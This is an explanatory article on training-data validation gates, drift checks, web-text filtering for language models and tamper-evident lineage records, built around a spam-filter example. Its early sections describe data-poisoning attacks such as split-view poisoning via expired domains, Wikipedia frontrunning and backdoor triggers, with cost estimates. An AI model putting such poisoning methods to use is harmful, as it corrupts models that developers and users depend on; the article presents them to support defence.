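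The NSA and its partners describe an attack on web data called split-view poisoning. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images, so later users get different images from those the list's creator saw. They say an attacker can often buy enough domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Including a hash of each image in the list would let users detect the replacement.

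A hash is much less useful against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a website shortly before someone takes a scheduled copy of it. The copy contains the bad edit from the beginning, so its hash still matches. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They advise people who publish such copies to randomise the order in which they copy pages, or to freeze edits long enough to review them. If the spam company downloads the forum's posts every Monday at nine, it has the same weakness. It could reduce the risk by taking only posts that moderators have had a week to inspect.

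The agencies' advice on telling attacks from drift, the natural change of data over time, would make a poor gate. They suggest that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to be drift and an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. But a spammer can add a few messages every week, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses it. Abrupt changes can also be innocent, as when many shops send out holiday offers on the same day. The agencies acknowledge that filtering malicious data from the largest datasets is "a best-effort endeavor".

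### NIST's assessment of poisoning defences

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025), reviews defences against each type of poisoning and finds serious limits in most of them. These limits help to explain why nobody has written a precise rule for detecting poisoning.

Many defences use training data sanitization, which removes suspicious examples before training. These methods rely on poisoned examples looking different from ordinary ones. In an early version, Nelson and colleagues tested each example by adding it to the training data and excluded it if the model's accuracy fell. This is slow, since the spam company would have to test 100,000 messages every week, though researchers have since found methods that need less computation. The early test also works only if a poisoned message measurably lowers accuracy on its own, and a message that plants a backdoor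 may not.

Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance is the easiest kind to notice, because it usually causes a large drop in standard performance metrics. But this drop appears after the company has already paid to train the model, so NIST notes that earlier detection is preferable.

Targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against". NIST cites a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that any defence has limits when an attacker targets a group of similar inputs, such as all email from one bank. The taxonomy recommends access controls, sanitization, and records that attest to a dataset's provenance and integrity, but only to reduce some of the risk. It also mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can influence the model. This may make the model less accurate, and an email filter that blocks more legitimate messages to protect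 against a rare attack might not be worth using.

Sanitization works best against backdoors when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the training data, and less well when the attack is stealthy. If attackers plant fewer messages, a gate is less likely to find them, but the backdoor is also less likely to work.

Most backdoor defences were also built for image classifiers and triggers that always look the same. Severi and colleagues found that some of these defences fail against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, which are closer to spam filters than image classifiers are. Khaddaj and colleagues showed more generally that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. If every delivery notice from one firm contains the same odd reference number, the number could be a trigger or the firm's customer code.

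One group of methods works without identifying the poisoned data. A company divides its training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote. If the spam company split its 100,000 messages into 50 groups of 2,000, a single poisoned message could change at most one of the 50 votes. Developers can calculate how many poisoned messages the training data could contain without changing a given decision. However, each model learns from far less data.

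In the taxonomy, provenance and integrity records come after sanitization, as a way to protect already cleaned data. If a company signs its files before checking them for poisoned data, the signatures may protect the poisoned data too.

In November 2026, NIST released a draft update to the taxonomy, SP 2400-102e2026, which adds a separate index of attacks on agentic systems. The draft is still open for comment, so the 2025 edition remains the finished text on poisoning defences.

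The draft refers to "SI" because of the executive order on "super intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the term covers everything that already counted as AI under federal law, including any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives that people set. The spam classifier is therefore a "super intelligence" system in NIST's new vocabulary, although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. Agencies don't have to rewrite older documents, so engineers will find both terms in current guidance.

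### Versions for banks and general-purpose models

Other organisations have adapted the AI RMF to their own fields. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, has 230 control objectives for banks and other financial firms, more than three times the number of subcategories in the AI RMF. Each control objective describes what a safeguard should achieve, which gives an auditor something to test. For example, an auditor can ask a bank for evidence that it reviewed the data behind its fraud model, though the bank still has to set the limits for that check.

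Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a profile of the AI RMF for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and similar products. It includes audits of training data, which are usually slower and broader than gates. Auditors might spend a month on a sample of the data, looking for things that no schema could describe, such as dangerous instructions or a source that nobody had permission to use. A gate checks every batch, but only against its existing rules. The two work well together because auditors who discover a new kind of false label can often write a rule to check for it in every later batch.

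### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The documents above are voluntary for private companies unless a contract or a regulator makes them mandatory, but Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers that break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

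Under Article 10, these providers must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. The practices must cover how providers collected, labelled and cleaned the data, what they assumed it would measure, where it came from, and which biases or gaps it might have. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose.

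This goes further than the AI RMF, in which NIST says only that provenance can assist transparency. But it doesn't require a gate that automatically halts a pipeline, so a provider could comply through careful manual review as long as the finished datasets met the standard. Article 15, on cybersecurity, separately addresses poisoning by requiring providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect attempts to manipulate training data.

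Providers don't have to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the email company would probably have no duty under Article 10 even then. If it used the same technology to sort job applications for employers in the EU, it would need to meet the December 2027 deadline.

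## How does a validation gate work?

NIST's documents leave the choice of checks and limits to each company, so someone has to turn "analyse the data" into a program that runs every week. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) describe the system Google built for this in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (usually cited as "Breck et al."). They argue that training data deserves as much care as the learning algorithm, because data errors can cancel out the benefits of a better algorithm.

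Google's system computes statistics for each new batch of data and compares them with a schema. It then compares them with the statistics of earlier batches and of the data that the released model receives. If something doesn't match, the system alerts an engineer. The alert works as a gate only if training can't start until someone has dealt with it.

By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes (several million gigabytes) of data a day. These figures are now seven years old. They show that the design could run on a very large scale, but they don't measure how many bad models it prevented. Google also released an open-source version, TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV). TFDV's designers wanted data scientists to be able to check small samples while still exploring their data, according to TensorFlow (2018), Google's open-source machine-learning project.

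TFDV is still available, and companies can also use Deequ, a similar tool built by Amazon's engineers. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta adopted techniques from both Google and Amazon but found that they didn't identify its failures precisely enough. Meta then built its own system.

### Statistics and the schema

The program first reads the batch and summarises each field. For the spam company's own 60,000 messages, it might record the average length, the number of different senders, the share of messages with no subject line, and the share with each label. Later steps use only this summary, which stays short even when the batch is very large.

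The schema turns expectations about each field into rules. In Google's design, a rule can set a field's type, the minimum share of examples that contain it, the number of values it may hold, and the values it may take. The spam company could require a sender in every message and a subject line in at least 95% of them. A rule can also record what a field means, such as that a text field holds only "TRUE" or "FALSE", or that a number field holds category codes, whose average is meaningless.

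Google's schema also gives each field a lifecycle stage, such as alpha, production or deprecated. If the spam company is experimenting with a sender reputation score that no released classifier uses, an error in that score shouldn't stop this week's training.

TFDV can draft a schema from a batch's statistics, which spares people the tedium of writing rules for hundreds of fields. According to TensorFlow, the drafting program is deliberately conservative, to avoid fitting the schema too closely to that batch. For example, if the longest message in the first batch has 9,000 characters, a schema that made that length the limit would reject a good message of 9,001 characters the following week.

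An engineer still has to review the draft, because the program bases it only on the batch. If a bug had deleted the sender from a third of the messages in that batch, the draft might allow a third of all future messages to have no sender.

The schema should change much less often than the statistics. When a batch breaks a rule, an engineer has to decide whether the data or the rule is wrong. Suppose the labelling vendor starts using a third label, "phishing". If the vendor's readers misunderstood their instructions, the company should return the file. If the company asked for the new label, an engineer should add it to the schema and have a colleague review the edit, as with a code change. If engineers approve every edit without checking it, the schema will eventually accept anything.

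### Comparison with live data

A batch can follow every rule in the schema and still differ from the data the model will receive after release. Engineers call this training-serving skew, and it often occurs because separate programs prepare the two sets of data.

One Google team used machine learning to decide how to collect customer feedback inside apps. Its checks found values in the live data that never appeared in the training data, because a text field was in lower case in the live data but in camel case, as in "newUser", in the training data. The team converted the training text to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved. Another Google team was moving to a new machine-learning platform when the checks found missing fields in a large share of its training examples. The team traced them to a bug in the program that generated the data.

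Both were ordinary software errors. The checks worked well because the errors clearly changed the statistics and an engineer could tell what was wrong by looking at the affected field.

### The arithmetic of a drift check

A drift check compares one batch with the batch before it. For a field with a fixed set of categories, TFDV uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any category's share. If p_i is the share of category i in the old batch and q_i is its share in the new one, the distance is:

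d(p, q) = max |p_i − q_i|

Suppose customers marked 20% of the company's own messages as spam last week and 26% this week. The share of "not spam" fell from 80% to 74%. Both shares changed by 6 percentage points, so the distance is 0.06. If the company's threshold is 0.05, the batch fails and the run stops.

An engineer can understand this measure without statistical training. A threshold of 0.05 means that no category's share may change by more than five percentage points, and when a batch fails, the program can report which category caused the failure.

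The measure can miss changes that are spread over many categories. Suppose the company sorts messages into ten topics, each with 10% of the messages. If five topics rise to 14% and five fall to 6%, a fifth of the messages have in effect moved to a different topic, but the distance is only 0.04. The measure also misses large relative changes in rare categories. If a topic grows from 0.1% to 3% of messages, it becomes thirty times as common, but the distance is only 0.029.

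Pooling the company's three sources causes a similar problem. If the spam share of the forum's 10,000 messages jumped from 50% to 90%, the share in the full set of 100,000 would rise by only four points. The company should check each source separately. It should also compare each batch with a fixed reference from, say, six months ago. A spam share that rose by four points a week would go from 20% to 32% in three weeks and still pass every weekly comparison. An attacker could also keep each change below the threshold.

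For numeric fields, such as message length, TensorFlow uses an approximate version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The program divides the range of values into bins and finds the share of messages in each. It then averages the old and new shares to get a middle distribution, m, and measures how far each batch is from it:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose 50% of last week's messages were short, 30% were medium and 20% were long, and this week the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The divergence is about 0.04, although two shares changed by 20 points. A threshold that works well for the L-infinity distance would therefore be a bad choice here.

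In both cases the user has to choose the threshold, and a company's past data is a good guide. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* mentions algorithms that propose thresholds from past measurements. Shankar and colleagues give a simple formula, in which the allowed range is the average of the last seven values plus or minus z standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their average. If the spam share over seven weeks was 19%, 20%, 21%, 20%, 22%, 19% and 19%, the average is 20% and the standard deviation is about 1.1 points. With z set to 3, the range is roughly 17% to 23%, so a week with 26% fails. A company whose spam share often swings by ten points would get a much wider range.

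### Why significance tests flag trivial changes

A gate could use a significance test instead of an arbitrary threshold. The test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance if nothing had changed. By convention, people often call a result significant when that probability is below 5%.

This doesn't work well for very large batches. For two batches of n messages each, the usual test divides the change in the spam share by its standard error:

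z = (q − p) / √(2r(1 − r) / n)

Here r is the spam share of the two batches combined, and the result is significant if z is above about 1.96 or below −1.96. With 60,000 messages in each batch, a rise from 20% to 20.5% gives a z of about 2.2, which is significant. With six million messages in each, a rise from 20% to 20.05% gives about the same z. The test would then stop the run, even though no customer would notice the effect of 0.05 percentage points more spam in the training data.

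The test estimates whether the data changed at all, but the company needs to know whether the change is large enough to harm the classifier. Real data nearly always changes, because people don't send exactly the same mixture of email every week.

Running more tests produces more false alerts. A pipeline that tests 20,000 fields once a day at a 5% significance level would produce about 1,000 alerts a day even if nothing had changed.

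Fixed thresholds, by contrast, work badly on small batches. If two batches of 100 messages both come from a population with 20% spam, their spam shares will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. For a small batch, the company could reasonably require a change to be both statistically significant and large before stopping the run.

### Block or warn?

TFDV warns the user when drift passes the threshold. The company has to decide whether the warning also stops training. Shankar and colleagues point out that blocking too rarely puts a broken model in service, but a company that blocks too often is left running a stale one. A stale spam filter, for example, will miss new scams.

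A broken batch can do damage for longer than expected. Suppose a new release of the Facebook app has a fault that disables sound. The model that ranks posts performs worse because its information about sound is wrong, and it then retrains on that information. When engineers repair the app, the model performs badly again because it has adapted to the broken data. Testing the new model before release may not help, because the test data probably has the same fault. At Meta, fixing such bugs often takes longer than the interval between retrainings.

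Models can tolerate many data errors. Accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant field breaks, and in a dataset with tens of thousands of fields, something is almost always broken. A gate that blocked data for every fault would rarely let any through.

A reasonable policy is to block data that is clearly unusable and warn about data that is only unusual. The spam company could block a file with no labels, or one with dates in the label column, without human review. It could warn about a drift of 0.03 and block at 0.05.

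The company could also put the gate after training. In Meta's design, a retrained model replaces the old one only if it performs well on test data and the data check passes. This wastes computing time when the data is bad, but the engineers can see how the model performed before they decide whether to use it. That might be worthwhile for the spam company, whose classifier is cheap to train. A developer spending millions of dollars on one training run would want to check the data first.

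### The cost of false alarms

Meta's engineers initially received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a field fell by more than 30%. So many of the alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Some got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

A gate made of many accurate checks can still stop too many good batches. Suppose the spam company runs 50 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of failing a good batch. The chance that at least one check fails a good batch is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so the company would stop roughly 20 good batches a year.

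Meta's replacement system, GATE, reduces the number of alerts by grouping fields that tend to rise and fall together. If one fault breaks 40 audio fields, the engineer gets a single alert for the group. The system computes six statistics for every field, including the average and the share of values present, and measures how unusual each statistic is compared with recent days. It then averages these scores within each group and compares the day with the most similar earlier days that had no known problem. A busy shopping day can therefore match an earlier busy day instead of being mistaken for a fault.

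Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 fields. With the system tuned to catch 90% of real failures, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) was on average 2.1 times that of an existing method. The ratio was 2.9 on the dataset with few failures but only 1.3 on the other, where models performed badly on about half the days.

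These results are encouraging but come from very little data. Under the strictest definition of failure, the first dataset had only about five bad days. A significance test on whole distributions matched GATE's precision in that case, probably because severe faults disturb entire distributions. However, that test was too slow for more than about 10,000 fields. GATE needed at least a week of daily data before its alerts were useful. A pipeline that retrains weekly would need nearly two months to collect the same number of batches.

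### Overrides and quarantine

Sometimes a gate will stop a batch that the company should use. For example, shops send far more advertising in the week before Christmas, and customers may mark more of it as spam. Someone other than the engineer with the deadline must be able to let that batch through.

The company should distinguish between an override and a change to the rules. An override releases one batch, for a written reason, under a named person's authority. A rule change, such as raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10, affects every later batch and needs more careful review. If the same check needs an override four weeks in a row, the threshold is probably wrong. The gate shouldn't allow overrides for some failures, such as a file whose hash doesn't match, because nobody can have a good reason to train on that file.

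While a person investigates, the batch needs to go into quarantine, a separate store that training programs can't read. The company should keep the original file there unchanged, along with the name of the failed check and the values that caused the failure, so that the decision can later become part of the lineage record. Meanwhile, the company can keep last week's classifier in service or train without the suspect source. Dropping the vendor's 30,000 messages is a risk because it changes the mixture of the remaining data, so the smaller training set should go through the gate too.

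Deleting the messages that failed and using the rest is fine when only a few rows are damaged. But if 8,000 of the vendor's messages have no label, and most of them are in Spanish, deleting them would leave the classifier with much less Spanish email to learn from. A repaired batch should therefore go through every check again, including the ones it passed the first time.

Quarantined batches also shouldn't be used as the baseline for later comparisons. If a bad week with 26% spam were the baseline, a normal week with 20% would fail. GATE avoids this by leaving days with known failures out of its comparisons.

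### Filtering text for language models

Developers train language models on billions of web pages, which have no labels and few fields. A schema can require each document to have some text and a web address, but it can't describe good writing, so developers use a long series of filters instead. Unlike a gate, a filter removes individual documents and lets the rest continue.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has documented this process in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its researchers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied these filters in order:

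| Filter | What it removes | Share of original documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Pages with banned words in their addresses | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too little ordinary text | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line editing | Documents with almost nothing left after removal of boilerplate | 2.8% |
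| Language | Documents that don't appear to be in English | 2.4% |
| Questionable sentences | Documents with many badly formed sentences | 3.7% |
| Quality classifier | Nothing at this stage | 0% |

Together the filters removed about 85% of the documents (the report gives both 84.6% and 84.9%) and left 38.7 billion. The work took about 1,030 hours on large rented computers and cost roughly $11,300, very little compared with the cost of training.

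The order of the filters affects these shares. A short page full of symbols counts under length because that filter came first, so a share 45 times as large as the address filter's doesn't make the length filter 45 times as useful. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a much smaller language model, reports that its filters kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 records. It doesn't credit any one filter with improving the model, because the researchers didn't train comparison models with individual filters removed.

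The same text can appear on thousands of web pages, and a model trained on it that many times may memorise it. The Olmo researchers first removed exact copies by comparing hashes of each document's text, which reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

Hashes can't find near-copies, such as a news story that appears on two websites with different footers. The researchers used MinHash to find these because it quickly estimates how much two documents overlap. The program breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words or parts of words. It then estimates the documents' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number found in either. If each has 100 sequences and they share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82.

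Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents would be impossibly slow. MinHash gives each document a list of numbers, arranged so that two documents agree on any given number with a probability equal to their similarity, s. The Olmo researchers used 26 groups of 11 numbers and treated two documents as possible duplicates if they matched on every number in at least one group. The chance of that is:

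1 − (1 − s^11)^26

For a similarity of 0.8, the chance is about 90%, and for 0.6 it is about 9%. A second, more exact comparison then removed false matches. *From Data to Device* (2026) also targets a similarity of 0.8 for a German model, but uses 9 groups of 13 numbers, so by the same formula its first step would find such a pair only about 40% of the time.

After removing near-copies, the Olmo researchers had 9.8 billion documents. They then deleted long repeated passages, which removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original number. The proportion removed varies between collections. For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, quality rules cut 1.7 billion documents to 731 million, and duplicate removal left 148 million.

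A quality classifier is a small model that scores how much a document resembles text the developers consider good. The Olmo researchers trained theirs with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. Their classifier therefore favors text like the good examples and may give a low score to a good poem or legal contract.

The researchers used the Olmo classifier only to sort the documents in each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels. They then chose how often to include each level in training. In one example, they discarded the lowest 40% of documents and repeated the top 5% seven times. A classifier error can therefore remove a good document or cause the model to see a bad one seven times.

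**Source lists and toxicity.** A program can check a page's address against a list of banned websites before reading the page, so the check takes little compute. These lists remove little. The address filter removed 0.9% of the Olmo documents, and two address filters in *FLUX* (2026), a study of another method for preparing web text, each removed about 0.01% of the text. Removing a small share can still matter if it contains the worst material.

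A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse, threats or sexual content. Some developers use simpler word lists, but a rule that rejects any page with a banned word would remove a news report that quotes an insult. The developers of the German model instead remove a document only when profane words make up more than a set proportion of it. The Olmo researchers' web filters block known adult sites but include no separate toxicity classifier.

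For a later stage of training, the Olmo researchers tested directly whether candidate datasets improved a model, which none of these filters does. They usually mixed about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from a candidate with the same amount of web text, briefly trained a model on the mixture, and compared it with a model trained only on web text. Four sets of machine-written text did worse than natural text in these tests, and the researchers left them out. This is close to a gate for a whole dataset, with the model's performance as the standard.

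**Human review.** People can read only a tiny fraction of a web collection, so developers use human judgements to design or train automatic filters. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the developers trained a classifier on 2,520 documents that people had labelled as high or low quality. The Olmo researchers used human annotators to help decide which types of PDF weren't meant for the public and which kinds of personal information to look for. They found that the type of document mattered, because a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Two language models then checked each PDF for personal information and classified its type, and rules based on the results removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

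Reviewers should also read a random sample of the documents the filters keep. If they read 300 and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the collection is harmful. In a collection of 9.7 billion documents, that could still leave almost 97 million harmful ones.

A company can also use a gate to check the filters. If the length filter usually removes 40% of a monthly crawl and suddenly removes 60%, the program that extracts text from web pages may have broken. The L-infinity distance between the two months is 0.20, and the same rule that stopped the spam company's batch would stop this one.

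## How is lineage recorded, and can the record be trusted?

A validation gate produces information about each batch, such as which checks it passed and who overrode a failure. If the labelling vendor admits in March that an employee falsified January's labels, the spam company will need that information and much more, along with some assurance that nobody has edited the records in the meantime.

### The lineage graph

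In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) released PROV, a standard model for describing where things come from. A PROV record is a graph with three kinds of points. An entity is a thing, such as a data file or a trained model. An activity, such as cleaning data or training a model, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an entity or activity.

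Lineage is recorded as points joined by labelled arrows that run from a result back to its origins. For example, a classifier "was generated by" a training run, which "used" a dataset, which "was attributed to" its supplier.

The spam company's graph for the second week of January has three source files, one each from the vendor, the forum and the company's own mail system. Each file has an arrow to the agent that supplied it. A merging activity used all three files to generate a set of 100,000 messages, and a cleaning activity used that set to generate a cleaned version. A training activity then used the cleaned set, the training program and its settings to generate classifier 2. The engineer who started the run is the agent associated with the training.

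Chapman and colleagues build their records on part of PROV and distinguish between using data and deriving data from it. If the cleaning program drops every message from senders on a blocklist, it uses the blocklist, but the surviving messages derive only from the original messages. They also record deletions, with an arrow from each deleted value to the step that removed it, because the final dataset contains no trace of a message dropped during cleaning.

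### Backward and forward queries

A backward query starts at a result and finds its sources. For classifier 2, the query follows the arrows to the training run, the cleaned set, the cleaning step, the merged set, the merging step and then the three files. It returns the vendor, the forum and the company's mail system, along with every program that handled their messages.

A forward query follows the same arrows in the opposite direction. Starting from the vendor's file, the program finds the merged set, the cleaned set and classifier 2. If another team trained a phishing detector on the same cleaned set, the query returns that model too, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

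The number of affected models depends on how the company retrains. If it trains each classifier from scratch on a new set of messages, the vendor's file directly affects only classifier 2. If it starts each week from the previous classifier, then classifier 3 derives from classifier 2, classifier 4 from classifier 3, and the query returns every classifier up to March. Stokes and colleagues record this kind of relationship with a pointer from the newer model to the one it started from.

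Classifier 2's mistakes can also influence the labels that customers supply the following week, because the classifier decides which messages reach their inboxes and people rarely report spam they never see. A complete graph would include an arrow from those labels to the classifier that was running at the time, but a tool that only tracks files wouldn't add it.

Chapman and colleagues describe 13 types of query, including some that find which step deleted a record and others that compare the data before and after each step. They chose several after reading questions on a web forum for data scientists. One user couldn't understand why a model's accuracy was misleadingly high. The cause was an unbalanced dataset, and a before-and-after query would have shown how each step changed the balance.

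### Levels of detail

The same graph can describe whole datasets or single values. For one week at the spam company, the levels might look like this, assuming that each message has 20 fields:

| Level | Data entities recorded at the start | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1 | Which training set produced this classifier? |
| File | 3 | Did the vendor's January file contribute? |
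| Record | 100,000 | Which copy of a duplicated message survived? |
| Value | 2,000,000 | Which step changed this message's date? |

File-level records would be enough to find the classifiers that used the vendor's January files, but they would help less in repairing the damage. If each of the vendor's 20 readers handled 1,500 messages and one reader falsified labels, a record-level system that included the reader's name would let the company remove just that reader's 1,500. With only file-level records, the company would have to discard all 30,000 or ask the vendor which ones that reader handled.

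Chapman and colleagues compare tools that work at different levels of detail. Vamsa, a dataset-level tool, analyses a program's code without running it and looks up each function in a prepared list of known operations. It recognised between 74% and 97% of the operations in its tests. MLInspect follows individual rows while the program runs. Chapman and colleagues' own tool follows individual values.

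The tool compares each table before and after a step to infer what kind of change occurred, so it doesn't need to analyze the code. Fewer missing values suggest that the step filled gaps, while fewer rows suggest that it deleted some. This lets the tool handle unfamiliar operations, but the lineage it records is sometimes a guess. If a custom function changes a column, the tool can find the changed values but can't always identify which inputs caused the changes, so it treats all of them as causes.

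### Steps that blur record-level tracing

Some common operations make it hard to say which original record a value came from.

**Joins.** A join combines matching rows from two tables. The spam company might join its messages to a table of sender reputations, giving each combined row two parents. If one reputation score is wrong, the error spreads to every message from that sender. Finding the parents afterwards can be slow. When Chapman and colleagues searched the input tables for each output row, it took 0.07 seconds per row. At that rate, 100,000 messages would take nearly two hours. They solved this by hashing every input row in advance and looking up the matches.

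**Aggregation.** Suppose the company adds a field with the spam rate for each sender's domain, and one domain sent 4,000 messages. The new value for that domain depends on all 4,000, and so does every later value that uses it. Chapman and colleagues call this a "provenance bottleneck". In the extreme case, an average over the whole dataset makes every output depend on every input. The record is still correct, but it can't help narrow down which inputs affected an output.

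When a step fills in missing values, the tool treats each value in the column as derived from every other value there, which overstates the dependence. For scaling, it understates the dependence because it links each result only to its own original value. For example, if a program scales message lengths to a range from 0 to 1, using the shortest and longest messages as the limits, one enormous message would change the scaled lengths of the others, but the tool would not record that link.

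Training programs usually shuffle their examples. If the company identifies messages by row number, shuffling makes those numbers useless, so each message needs an identifier that it keeps through every step. The order can also affect the trained model, so to reproduce a run, engineers need to record the random seed, the starting number the program uses to generate the order.

Developers often augment a training set by adding altered copies of its examples. The spam company might take a message offering "free money" and create five versions with different misspellings. If the original has a false label, all five copies have it too. The lineage record therefore needs to link each copy to its original. Without those links, the company could delete the original and leave the copies in place.

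Training is the tightest bottleneck in the lineage graph because it turns 100,000 messages into one model. Chapman and colleagues stop tracing just before training.

### The cost of detailed records

Chapman and colleagues tested their tool on a laptop with three small, widely used datasets. The largest was a census table with 32,561 rows and 15 columns, which went through five preparation steps. Recording every value added 28 seconds and produced about 3.9 million entities, 9.7 million relations and 1.04 gigabytes of data. The two smaller datasets, with 1,000 and 7,214 rows, each took less than two seconds and needed 20 and 71 megabytes.

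For the census table, this comes to about 32 kilobytes per row. At the same rate, the spam company would need around 3 gigabytes a week for its 100,000 messages, which is easy to store. A collection of 9.7 billion web documents, the number left after the Olmo researchers' filters, would need about 300 terabytes. The comparison is rough, because web documents have few columns, but it helps explain why value-level records suit small tables better than web text.

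The size of the lineage record also depends on how many values a step changes. In larger tests with synthetic data, correcting some invalid birth dates in a 16-gigabyte table produced 550 kilobytes of lineage records. Joining two tables totaling about 1.4 gigabytes produced 3.04 gigabytes of records, more than twice the size of the data. Chapman and colleagues describe their software as a prototype and didn't test it at the scale of a commercial system.

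### Capture tools

Most companies start with tools that keep records for whole datasets, files and training runs. Weights & Biases and MLflow are experiment trackers, which log the settings, results and files of each run. Kubeflow Pipelines runs a sequence of steps and records the inputs and outputs of each. LakeFS keeps successive versions of data, so that a training run can refer to an exact version. OpenLineage is an open format that different data tools can use to report their inputs and outputs.

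These tools help when everyone is honest and careful, but their records are weaker evidence in a dispute. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), an Intel proposal for verifiable lineage records, notes that experiment trackers typically store metadata without authenticating it. An engineer with the right password could change the entry for January, and an auditor might have no way to tell.

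Software developers have had a similar problem with the programs they distribute, and several of their tools also work for data and models. SLSA provides guidance and a format for recording how software was built. With in-toto, a project's owner can specify who should carry out each step and in what order, and users can check that this happened. Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures. Bills of materials, which list a product's components, often accompany these records.

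### Making records tamper-evident

Tamper-evident records let people detect changes, but don't prevent them. The simplest method is to store a hash of every file with its lineage entry. If an engineer edits the cleaned dataset by hand just before training, the hash of the file that enters training won't match any output the cleaning step recorded, which shows that a step went unrecorded.

A single hash covers a whole file, so checking one message means having all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a file of four messages, a program computes a hash for each: h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then joins them in pairs and hashes each pair:

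h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one value after the other. The program combines the two results in the same way to get the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄). A change to any message changes the root.

To prove that the third message was in the file, the company supplies the message, h₄ and h₁₂. An auditor who already has the root can compute h₃, combine it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combine that with h₁₂, and compare the result with the root. The auditor does not need to see the other three messages.

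This scales well because each level halves the number of hashes. A tree for 100,000 messages has 17 levels above the messages' own hashes, so a proof needs at most 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. For 9.7 billion documents, a proof needs at most 34 hashes. The company should hash each message together with its label. Otherwise, someone could change "spam" to "not spam" without changing the root.

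Hashes and Merkle trees don't identify who created a file. If the vendor publishes a file and its hash on the same website, an attacker who can change the site can replace both. A digital signature is stronger because only someone with the vendor's private key can produce it. The company checks the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the key belongs to the vendor.

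An attestation is a signed statement about a step in the pipeline. For example, the cleaning program might sign a statement that version 4.2 of its code took a file with one hash and produced a file with another. If each attestation also contains the hash of the previous one, they form a chain. Anyone who alters an old attestation will break its link to the next.

Signatures still don't prove when a file was signed, because the signer sets the date. In March, the dishonest employee could create a corrected January file, sign it with the vendor's key and date it 12 January. A public, append-only log makes this much harder. If the vendor had to log each file's hash on delivery, the replacement's hash would appear after entries from February. Stokes and colleagues use a ledger partly because it preserves the order of publication.

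### Signed manifests

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft combine several of these methods in VAMP, a system they adapted from an earlier one for authenticating photographs and video. The creator of each dataset, program or model writes a manifest, a small file that contains a description, one or more hashes and pointers to the manifests of whatever the object came from. The creator then signs the manifest and can place it, or its hash, in a public ledger.

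After training, the developer writes a signed record, called a manifest, for the new model. It points to the manifests of the training and validation data, and these pointers make up the lineage graph. A manifest can be stored inside the file it describes or in a separate file beside it, so a company doesn't have to change a format that its existing programs expect. For example, the manifest for training.csv would be stored in training.csv.man.

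VAMP can hash a small dataset as a whole or a large one in chunks. It can also hash each minibatch, a small group of examples that the model processes together. A training program could then check each minibatch when reading it and detect changes made after training began. However, developers usually choose the minibatch size by experiment, so the dataset's creator would need to calculate a separate set of hashes for every size developers might try.

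Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but don't report how much it slows training. They assume that all of VAMP's computers, software tools and databases are secure, on the grounds that its designers made security their main concern. This assumption matters a great deal because an attacker who controls the computer that prepares a dataset can change the labels just before the program computes the hash, and the manifest will then protect the changed labels.

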